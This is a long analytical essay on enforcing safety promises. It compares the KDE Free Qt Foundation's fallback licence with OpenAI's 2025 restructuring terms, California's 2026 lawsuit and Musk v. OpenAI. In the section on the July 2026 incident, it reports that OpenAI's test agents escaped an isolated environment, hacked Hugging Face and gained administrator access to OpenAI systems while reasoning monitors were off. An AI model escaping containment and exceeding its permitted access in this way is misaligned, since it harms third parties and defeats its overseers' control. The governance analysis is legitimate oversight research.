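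The BSD licence would remove most of that reason to pay and let a rival sell its own closed version of Qt. Complying with the agreement costs the company much less, because its business stays as it is. The penalty also grows with the temptation to break the agreement, since the more customers pay for Qt, the more the company loses if the code becomes free for any use.

The foundation's right covers only free editions and published code, so it would not apply to a better version that the company had developed in private and sold only to customers. By the time the foundation could act, its copy might be 15 months out of date. The foundation also could not make the company's programmers keep working on the BSD version. The penalty would hurt an owner less if the owner could improve Qt so quickly that customers no longer wanted the old code.

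### Four owners and five agreements

| Agreement | Owner | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Trolltech | Created the fallback, with a 12-month limit |
| 2004 | Trolltech | Stated the purpose more precisely |
| 2009 | Nokia | Reflected Nokia's takeover and its decision to offer Qt under the LGPL |
| 2013 | Digia | Continued the terms after Digia bought Qt |
| 2015 | The Qt Company, now Qt Group | Added Windows and Apple's systems to Linux and Android, and updated the licences |

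The most worrying period for KDE began in 2011, when Nokia changed its smartphone strategy and no longer had much use for Qt. KDE (2012) maintained that any buyer would inherit Nokia's obligation. Digia bought Qt in September 2012 and signed a letter accepting all the existing terms.

The 2015 agreement bars the company from transferring the copyrights in a way that would leave it unable to keep its promises, unless the buyer first agrees to be bound by them. Nokia and Digia also remain responsible under their own agreements for anything their successors cannot fulfil, which gives a seller some reason to care who the buyer is. None of Qt's buyers acquired the foundation, so the promise kept an independent enforcer, unlike DeepMind's promise on weapons.

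The agreement's effect in insolvency is less certain. KDE (2004) announced that the fallback would apply if free releases stopped for any reason, including Trolltech's liquidation, and the foundation's page on KDE's website still describes the agreements as valid in a bankruptcy. But the 2015 text has no specific insolvency clause. The foundation would have a good argument that the licence survives, because the licence is irrevocable and the agreement binds the company's successors and legal representatives. An administrator who stopped the free releases would also start the 12-month period. A court might still have to decide whether the licence survived, and no owner of Qt has yet gone bankrupt.

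The renegotiations gave each side something it wanted. In 2015 KDE gained protection on more systems (Schmidt-Wischhöfer, 2016, *Qt is Guaranteed to Stay Free and Open*), while the company could offer new add-ons under the GPL alone, which gives makers of closed software more reason to buy a licence. In a talk abstract, KDE credits the agreement with bringing the project into negotiations whenever an owner wanted to change the licences, a role Redis's contributors did not have in 2024.

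### The 2020 dispute

In January 2020 the Qt Company announced that only paying customers would get long-term-support releases, which receive fixes for years without disruptive changes. The company's *Qt offering changes 2020* (2020) argued that this would make the paid version more attractive to businesses, and that the revenue would improve Qt for everyone. The company would also require an account to download ready-to-run copies, partly so that it could contact companies using the free version. A KDE developer's reply, Calligra's *About “Qt offering changes 2020”* (2020), took this to be the main reason for the accounts, since they would help the company's salespeople find potential customers.

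The foundation and the company had by then been negotiating a new agreement for two years. KDE wanted to replace the 12-month allowance with immediate free releases, and the company wanted changes that would make its business more profitable, such as permission to sell Qt in bundles with other software. On 8 April Olaf Schmidt-Wischhöfer, one of KDE's two representatives, warned in *Qt, Open Source and corona* (2020) that the company had told KDE it might restrict all releases to paying customers for their first 12 months. He wrote that the company had cited a greater need for short-term revenue because of the pandemic, and that it would reconsider only if KDE made concessions elsewhere.

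The company replied the next day that the online discussions "do not reflect the views or plans of The Qt Company" (Holländer, 2020). Holländer did not say whether the company's negotiators had raised the idea in private, and a company can consider a step without planning it, so both accounts may be true.

Some KDE supporters suspected a bluff and wanted to answer it with a credible threat. In the same discussion, Brauch (2020) agreed with a proposal to prepare a fork, which would give KDE a head start if the talks failed. KDAB, a consultancy that depends on Qt, made that threat more credible. Its chief commercial officer, Adam (2020), promised that if The Qt Company delayed every free release, KDAB would help maintain a community version and arrange commercial support for it. Bruhin (2020), who maintains a web browser built on Qt, wrote that a year's delay in security updates would be unacceptable.

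The company never introduced the general delay, but it did restrict long-term releases. It released Qt 5.15.3 to paying customers in March 2021 and published the free edition one day short of a year later, according to Phoronix's *Commercial-Only Qt 5.15.3 LTS Now Released As Open-Source*. The timing is good evidence that the contract constrained the company, because an owner acting only out of goodwill had no reason to choose that week. It also shows that the company was using the contract's deadline to schedule its free releases.

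Many of KDE's programs could not yet move to Qt 6, so KDE had to fill the gap. In April 2021, *Announcing KDE's Qt 5 Patch Collection* (Pol, 2021) introduced a public set of fixes for the last free version. The collection added no new features and took only fixes that Qt's own reviewers had approved, so it was not a fork. In *Commercial LTS Qt 5.15.4 released*, Hein (2021), then vice president of KDE e.V., called the extra work a distraction but expected the problem to ease with Qt 6, since a new ordinary release would usually be available before older ones became customer-only. The agreement had protected users against a permanent closure, but it did not spare them a year of inconvenience.

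The delays continue. Qt Project's *Qt 6.5.12 LTS Commercial released* (2026) announced a version for customers in March 2026, and three months later Sundqvist's *Qt 6.5.9 Opensource released* (2026) announced a free version three updates behind. Relations have nevertheless improved. The Qt Company's *Celebrating 30 years of KDE at Akademy 2026* (2026) calls KDE the largest open-source community building on Qt. OSnews reports that Volker Hilsheimer, Qt's chief maintainer and one of the company's members on the foundation's board, values KDE for adopting new versions early, which gives other users confidence. An owner with such reasons might have kept Qt free without a contract, so we cannot credit the agreement alone.

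The foundation has never used its licence, and its representatives are collecting ideas for a sixth agreement. KDE (2025) calls for a clearer definition of what counts as Qt. The board must also decide when to replace the X Window System, the Linux display software named in the agreement, with its successor, Wayland. Three of the four board members must approve that change, so KDE cannot make it alone. The same report mentions that the foundation recovered access to its bank account with help from the company's staff in Oslo. The statutes make Qt's owner pay any costs that the foundation cannot cover, which would be awkward if the two ever went to court.

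### What would have to change for AI

The Qt agreement had several advantages that an AI safety commitment may lack. Anyone can tell whether a free release is late. The foundation can copy the code without the company's help. KDE is an organized group that uses Qt every day, so it notices a missing release at once and has its own reasons to complain. The remedy also gives KDE much of what the promise was meant to secure.

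A trigger for an AI company should be just as easy to check. "The company releases a model before a named outside tester has published its report" is an event with a date, so it would be easier to verify than "the company stops putting safety first," which could be argued over for years. Other possible triggers are ending the tester's access or changing the safety policy without an agreed outsider's consent. Because the release trigger is so specific, a company could avoid it with a shallow test. The agreement would therefore have to specify who chooses the tester and what access it gets. It would also need a rule like Qt's against moving the work into a product with another name.

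In a similar agreement for AI safety, the timing would need to change most. Qt's owner promises to publish something, so it can repair a breach by publishing late. A safety commitment often requires a company to test a model before releasing it, and a later test cannot undo harm the model has already caused. A fallback that takes 15 months to take effect might punish the company only after it had replaced the model. For the most dangerous models, the guardian would need the power to block a release.

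The choice of forfeited asset is harder still.

| Asset the company would forfeit | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum held by a third party | Simple to transfer, and could pay for safety research | A rich company may treat it as a fee |
| Shares | Their value rises with the company's | Without enough votes, the new owner cannot stop a release |
| The right to appoint directors or veto releases | Lets a guardian restore the broken safeguard | Investors may resist, and the guardian itself could be captured |
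| Safety tools and research | Useful to other developers | Costs the company little, and published tests are easier to cheat |
| Model weights or training code | Very costly to lose | Publication could cause the harm the promise was meant to prevent |

Suppose a developer would forfeit $500 million for skipping an outside test, but expects an early release to earn it $2 billion. It would net $1.5 billion by breaking the promise. The penalty Qt's owner faces rises with the value of its product, and forfeiting shares or control rights would replicate that better than forfeiting a fixed sum.

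Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, look like the closest equivalent to Qt's code. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If a company released a model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing the weights as a penalty would give everyone an untested model that nobody could monitor or withdraw. Publishing the training code could help less careful developers build similar systems. A responsible guardian would refuse to carry out the penalty, and the company would know that, so the threat would deter very little.

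Using an older model's weights would reduce both the danger and the deterrent, because the same abilities often make a model valuable and dangerous. The guardian could instead pass the current weights confidentially to a government testing body. That would allow an independent test, but it would create another copy for someone to steal, and the company could keep selling the model.

Transferring control avoids these problems. The company could give a guardian special shares in advance, whose votes take effect only when a trigger occurs, much as the foundation already holds its licence. The company's charter would have to prevent other shareholders from cancelling those votes without the guardian's consent. The guardian would also need its own money and technical staff, because the public has no group like KDE's programmers that would notice a missing safety test.

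The original design is much better suited to a promise to publish. An AI company could commit to releasing its safety test results within 30 days of each launch, after removing details that would help attackers. Outsiders could see whether the report was late, and the company could still publish it. If it did not, a right granted in advance could let an outside evaluator publish the results it already held.

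## OpenAI's restructuring and its terms with two attorneys general

KDE got its fallback rights from a company that already owned Qt, whereas OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a business. The leaders of that business then proposed ending the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on terms that set out how much control the nonprofit keeps.

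### From nonprofit to capped-profit company

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of work, "benefits all of humanity" rather than to advance "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes both phrases from the articles of incorporation.

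OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to expand its research. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the other safeguards: the nonprofit managed the business, the mission came before profit in every decision, and the nonprofit alone would govern any AGI. Microsoft, a longtime backer, received rights to OpenAI's technology, except AGI.

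On paper, the nonprofit's board had about as strong a position as a guardian can have, since it could dismiss the chief executive without anyone's consent.

### The dismissal that did not last

The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

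The dispute does not seem to have been mainly about safety. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then a director, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors had the authority to make the decision, whatever its merits.

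The directors had no way to keep OpenAI running without Altman. A court could have confirmed the dismissal but could not have ordered the staff to stay. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company without the people who built its models. The threat of departure, which can restrain an owner in open-source software, overrode the board that served as OpenAI's guardian, and other people took the departing directors' seats.

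A board that blocked the launch of a valuable model could face the same pressure, because investors and employees who own shares stand to lose money from a delay.

### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), which would "run and control" the whole business. The nonprofit would own some of the shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion, and run charitable programs in health care, education and science. The charity would have received money in place of control, as at Blue Cross of California.

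Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October in response to news of the plan, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Not For Private Gain argued to them that removing the nonprofit's control would threaten its charitable purpose and breach a special duty to its beneficiaries. This argument closely follows the Delaware Supreme Court's description of that duty in *Oberly v. Kirby*.

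In May 2025 the nonprofit's board changed course. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that the nonprofit would "remain in control" and become a large shareholder in the new PBC. The letter attributes the change to the board's deliberation, its consultation with civic leaders and its talks with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both officials had leverage because the deal had not closed, whereas Gary Mendoza had to recover Blue Cross's assets after his department had approved its restructuring.

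Some critics thought the new plan still conceded too much. Not For Private Gain objected to the weaker duties of PBC directors. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit and argued that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

The restructuring, which OpenAI calls a recapitalization, closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and held 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

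### Who appoints the directors

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) is a signed agreement between Bonta and the nonprofit. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with nearly the same conditions. California's main additions keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state and refer to the charitable assets it holds there.

Both sets of terms depend on the *Class N shares*, a special class of stock that the foundation holds. As long as it holds these shares, the foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. It can give up the shares only if its own board decides to.

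Shareholders other than the foundation can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain cites a provision of the PBC's certificate that lets two-thirds of the shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow shareholdings, the other owners had 74% of the vote when the deal closed, so they could reach two-thirds without the foundation only if about nine-tenths of their shares, including Microsoft's, voted together. The foundation would then appoint the replacements. These terms limit what hostile shareholders can do quickly, but a director who expects to be removed may still be more cautious about opposing them.

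The memorandum also gives the foundation consent rights. The PBC needs its written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create new stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some shares called Class B;
- alter its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

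The foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new PBC mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. California requires the same notice before either headquarters leaves the state. A notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts, so OpenAI cannot use up the 21 days by withholding information. Bonta can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

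Bonta cannot veto it, however, whereas ICANN stopped the .org sale by refusing its approval. If Bonta says nothing for 21 days, the foundation can go ahead. If he objects, he must persuade OpenAI or ask a court to intervene.

### Safety decisions and the power to halt a release

OpenAI's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". They may not take the stockholders' financial interests into account, although directors of a PBC usually balance those interests against others.

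If the safety staff want another month to test a model, and the delay would cost $500 million in sales, the board is not allowed to count the lost sales as a reason to refuse. But if the board treats the delay as an ordinary business decision, such as which customers to serve, it can weigh the lost sales as usual. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it separates the two kinds of decision. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not clearly cover lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict.

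The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the nonprofit, oversees these decisions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly share. According to the memorandum, the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

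The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC was to create that right, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the PBC must wait for the committee's approval or may proceed unless the committee objects. The difference matters because the committee's part-time directors can object only to actions they know about. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

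### Which terms are in the charter, and who can change them

Some of these protections are in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, some in contracts between the two OpenAI organizations, and some only in the agreements with the states.

| Term | Where it is written | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation appoints PBC directors | PBC certificate, backed by both states' terms | The PBC, with the foundation's approval after 21 days' notice |
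| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | PBC certificate, backed by both states' terms | The PBC, with the foundation's approval |
| The committee approves safety and security actions | Contract between the foundation and the PBC | The foundation and the PBC, which must promptly send California any material amendment |
| The committee can halt a release | The nonprofit's grant of authority, backed by both states' terms | The nonprofit, with advance notice to California |
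| The PBC gives the foundation staff and technology without charge | Support and services agreement | The foundation and the PBC; it cannot end without the foundation's written consent |
| Public reports, regular meetings and notice periods | The agreements with the states | In California, the attorney general and the nonprofit together |

The notice rules have gaps. OpenAI must give California advance notice of a new PBC mission, but an amendment that only narrowed the meaning of "safety and security" might not count as a new mission. OpenAI must send California an amended approval contract only after the parties have changed it. Under the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release, but the same paragraph implies that the nonprofit may change the committee's authority after giving notice.

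OpenAI also has a statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, which is separate from its corporate charter. It contains a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival. The memorandum requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC will use. Not For Private Gain calls this an important concession but points out that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the PBC legally.

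The parties to the memorandum are the nonprofit and Bonta, so to enforce the terms that concern the PBC, Bonta would probably have to press the nonprofit to use its powers, or rely on other laws that apply to the PBC directly. Neither party can end the memorandum alone, so a new board or attorney general inherits it. But a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI or not enforce the memorandum, and the public has no vote in either decision.

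### Overlapping boards

Almost every change in the table needs the foundation's consent, but nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board. When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only one of the foundation's eight directors who did not. The other seven could approve a change as PBC directors and then consent to it as foundation directors.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to keep mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because a foundation whose directors never saw the business from inside would depend on managers for information, and two hostile boards might paralyze the company. The attorneys general accepted the overlap on condition that, within a year, a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. They also required directors who serve on both boards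 to receive annual training from the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

Critics doubt that training can deal with a conflict this large. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, considers the final terms stronger than the earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain warned that if the directors' main loyalty is to the PBC, the foundation's power to hire and fire them becomes "effectively meaningless". That power could even protect them from shareholders who wanted to remove them.

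Directors' business ties add to the problem. By September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six with commercial links to OpenAI or its market. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Altman has invested in OpenAI's suppliers. Having a customer on the board does not prove capture, since a customer may want safe products as much as anyone. The state terms require most PBC directors to be independent, but they let the PBC's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgment, and the board's members have a stake in that decision.

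### The 26% stake

The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed, more than four times the figure reported for the first plan. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose. Jennings had hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction.

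Whether the price was fair depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes, because the foundation gave up its right to profits above the cap. Suppose that, under the old structure, the first $1 trillion would have gone to investors and employees, except for the 2% that news reports in 2023 said the nonprofit would receive. If OpenAI eventually pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $10 billion under the old structure and $130 billion under the new one. If it pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets about $9 trillion under the old structure and $2.6 trillion under the new one. On these assumptions, the foundation gave up most of a very large but unlikely payout in exchange for a larger share of any total below about $1.3 trillion.

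The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI expects the foundation to become the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success, but has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring. Not For Private Gain feared that the warrant would bias the safety committee towards speed. The warrant depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a reckless launch that later ruined the company would hurt the foundation too. But the warrant still gives the foundation a financial reason to want very rapid growth, and the public would bear much of the harm from an accident.

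New investment can shrink the foundation's stake. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, though it was then worth about $190 billion. This dilution would not affect the Class N shares, but it would make it easier for other stockholders to assemble the two-thirds they need to remove directors.

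In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of labor, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to order a new independent valuation before any stock market listing. It argued that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury decided in the company's favor, suggested that OpenAI had withheld facts from Bonta. His promise not to object to the restructuring depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If the coalition is right, he could argue that the promise no longer binds him, but he would be trying to undo a deal that had already closed.

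### What happens after a breach

The memorandum sets no penalty if OpenAI misses a report, ignores the committee or weighs profit in a safety decision. OpenAI would forfeit no money or shares, and no power would pass to anyone else. Bonta can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and a judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply. The KDE Free Qt Foundation, by contrast, could use its licence without a court order.

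Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, dismissed the arrangement as "a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). That description is hard to defend, since Jennings had been reviewing the plans for a year and Bonta for a year and a half. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

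The terms may have made oversight more regular. Members of the nonprofit board's strategy committee must be available to meet Bonta's staff twice a year, and senior PBC managers must be available every quarter. The PBC must also publish a progress report at least annually, which is more than Delaware's statute requires. These reports could help officials notice drift, but someone has to read them critically and be willing to sue.

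### Changes in 2026

The foundation was slow to hire its own staff. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of the foundation's staff supported the safety committee. In court testimony in May 2026, Taylor called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the directors share that view, the committee may have ample legal authority but little independent ability to check what the PBC tells it.

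On 21 July David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that buys OpenAI's services, joined both boards. On 9 September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, to its own board and to the safety committee. He attends PBC board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He denied that joining was an endorsement of OpenAI's practices and asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment gives the committee a member who knows the technical subject and has stated his concerns publicly.

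The appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. The memorandum requires "at least one current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that an existing member should have left the PBC's board, but OpenAI added a newcomer instead. The foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom serve on both boards, so those nine can still outvote Kolter and Christiano on any change that needs the foundation's consent.

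A stock market listing would test the structure further. Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported a preliminary filing that June. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. The foundation should be able to use its consent rights to insist on this, but only if its directors are willing to disappoint the new investors.

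### Has the committee stopped a model?

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." It had delayed other releases by asking for more information before its final review, and he recalled no pushback. Not For Private Gain therefore counts OpenAI as compliant on this point.

His testimony is the best public evidence that the power works, but it is limited because nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee is older than the restructuring, so the delays may have happened before the state terms took effect. There is no public record of the committee permanently blocking a release, or of the company resisting a very expensive delay.

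A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to isolate them. Hundreds of agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, got out and spent about two and a half days breaking into the platform. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

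According to Not For Private Gain, the warnings began in May, when OpenAI's staff noticed agents exchanging messages. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

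The power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because the danger arose before there was anything to release. The committee also has general authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could arguably have required safer tests, but only if someone had told it about the warnings. No public account shows whether anyone did. OpenAI later announced that the committee would oversee its investigation. In August the company paused some training and testing under its own security rules, and nothing published indicates that the committee ordered the pause.

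### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the foundation and the PBC over the attack. The announcement from the California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases its claims on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the memorandum. Its introduction does not mention the 2025 agreement, the safety committee or the rule that only the mission counts. The state could bring the same claims against a company that had never been a charity.

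They are also easier to support with evidence. To show a breach of the mission-only rule, Bonta might have to prove what directors were thinking when they made a decision. To show that OpenAI misled the public, he can compare its assurances about monitoring with what its staff did. He can also sue the PBC directly, without first asking the foundation's directors to discipline a company that most of them help to run.

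Unlike the memorandum, the unfair competition law provides for penalties, though they may be small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the civil penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled. Any penalty the foundation paid would come out of charitable funds.

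The dispute over information shows a weakness in the memorandum's meeting rights, which are of limited use if OpenAI's managers can decide what to bring. OpenAI had promised to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" in connection with the regular meetings. Yet he had to issue subpoenas, and he complains that the company answered them with published material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

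OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, argued that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

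The complaint quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The warning appears in Christiano's statement on joining the foundation's board, so the state is using a director's words against the charity he helps govern.

Bonta is also asking for court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices. If he wins them, later managers would need a judge's permission, not just a change in company policy, to drop the required safeguards. Disobeying the orders could put OpenAI in contempt of court.

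## Musk v. OpenAI: who can enforce a founding promise, and how soon they must sue

As California's attorney general, Bonta had the right to sue OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, first had to persuade a judge that he had the right to sue over its mission. He did, but in May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, so no one decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise.

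### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

California's Corporations Code lists the people who can sue over the misuse of a nonprofit corporation's charitable assets:

- the attorney general;
- a *relator*, a private person whom the attorney general authorizes to sue and who normally pays for the case;
- an officer or director of the corporation;
- the corporation itself, or a member acting on its behalf;
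- someone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, such as a right to take them back if the charity misuses them.

Donors are not on the list unless they reserved an interest of that kind. California's courts also let anyone with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust sue. That phrase comes from the 1964 case in which the state's highest court let some trustees of the college of osteopathy sue, partly because an attorney general cannot realistically police every charity alone.

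Delaware relies more on its attorney general, as the dispute over Howard Hughes's medical charity showed. A nonprofit's members can sue on its behalf, but many charities have no members apart from their directors. In 2008 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to let a director who owned no shares sue on behalf of a business corporation, and a court might refuse a charity's dissenting director for the same reason. In either state, a donor with a signed gift agreement is better placed because he can sue on the contract.

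The law limits who can sue to enforce a charity's mission, mainly to protect charities from harassment. If any of a charity's 10,000 donors could sue, it might have to defend itself in several courts at once, against people who disagree about what its mission is, and spend charitable money on lawyers. Trustees and directors can sue because they are few and already have a duty to look after the charity. But enforcement can fail if the attorney general does nothing and the directors all agree with one another.

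### Musk's claims and OpenAI's defences

Musk gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and paid $12.7 million in office rent between 2016 and 2020. He argued, largely from messages, that the money came with conditions. In 2015 Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that they must discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction". Altman later described a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

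In September 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more capital, Musk told the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, gave a similar assurance. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a for-profit benefit corporation three months after saying they were committed to the nonprofit, "then it was a lie".

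Musk sued in federal court on 5 August 2024. He dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, which left three:

- **Breach of charitable trust.** Musk argued that he had given the money for an open-source nonprofit, and that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had turned it into a closed, for-profit business.
- **Unjust enrichment.** He argued that they had unfairly kept the benefit of his gifts. Brockman's stake in the company was worth about $30 billion.
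- **Aiding and abetting.** He accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach through investments totalling $13 billion.

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

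OpenAI (2025) replied that Musk had no standing, that his gifts had not created a trust and that he had sued too late. At the trial, its lawyers also argued that the charity had spent his money years earlier, and that he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business. A judge can refuse a remedy to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter.

### The early rulings on standing and the trust

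In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She wrote that it was still "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a trust, in the order quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered an early trial, and Fortune (2025) reported that she was inclined to stop the restructuring if a trust existed.

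Gonzalez Rogers dealt with standing more fully in January 2026, in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). She held that California follows the current Restatement of trust law, which expressly allows a settlor, the person who creates a trust, to sue to enforce a charitable trust. The 1959 version had expressly barred such suits. She also relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor had paid for a professorship at UCLA on condition that the gift would move to another medical school if UCLA did not meet its terms. UCLA failed to hire a qualified professor, and the court let the donor sue.

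OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in the cash by donating it through intermediaries. These were mostly *donor-advised funds*, which are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because the funds had followed Musk's advice and a contrary rule would leave many gifts with no one to enforce their terms. OpenAI further argued that California's list of who may sue did not apply to a Delaware corporation. She applied it anyway, since OpenAI's assets, main office and alleged breaches were all in California.

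The ruling helps donors, but other courts need not follow it. A federal trial judge was predicting how California's courts would read California law, and those courts may disagree. Part of her reasoning also looks weak. She found that Musk had a special interest partly because he had kept a right to "advise", but that right let him suggest to the funds' managers which grants to make and gave him no say over OpenAI.

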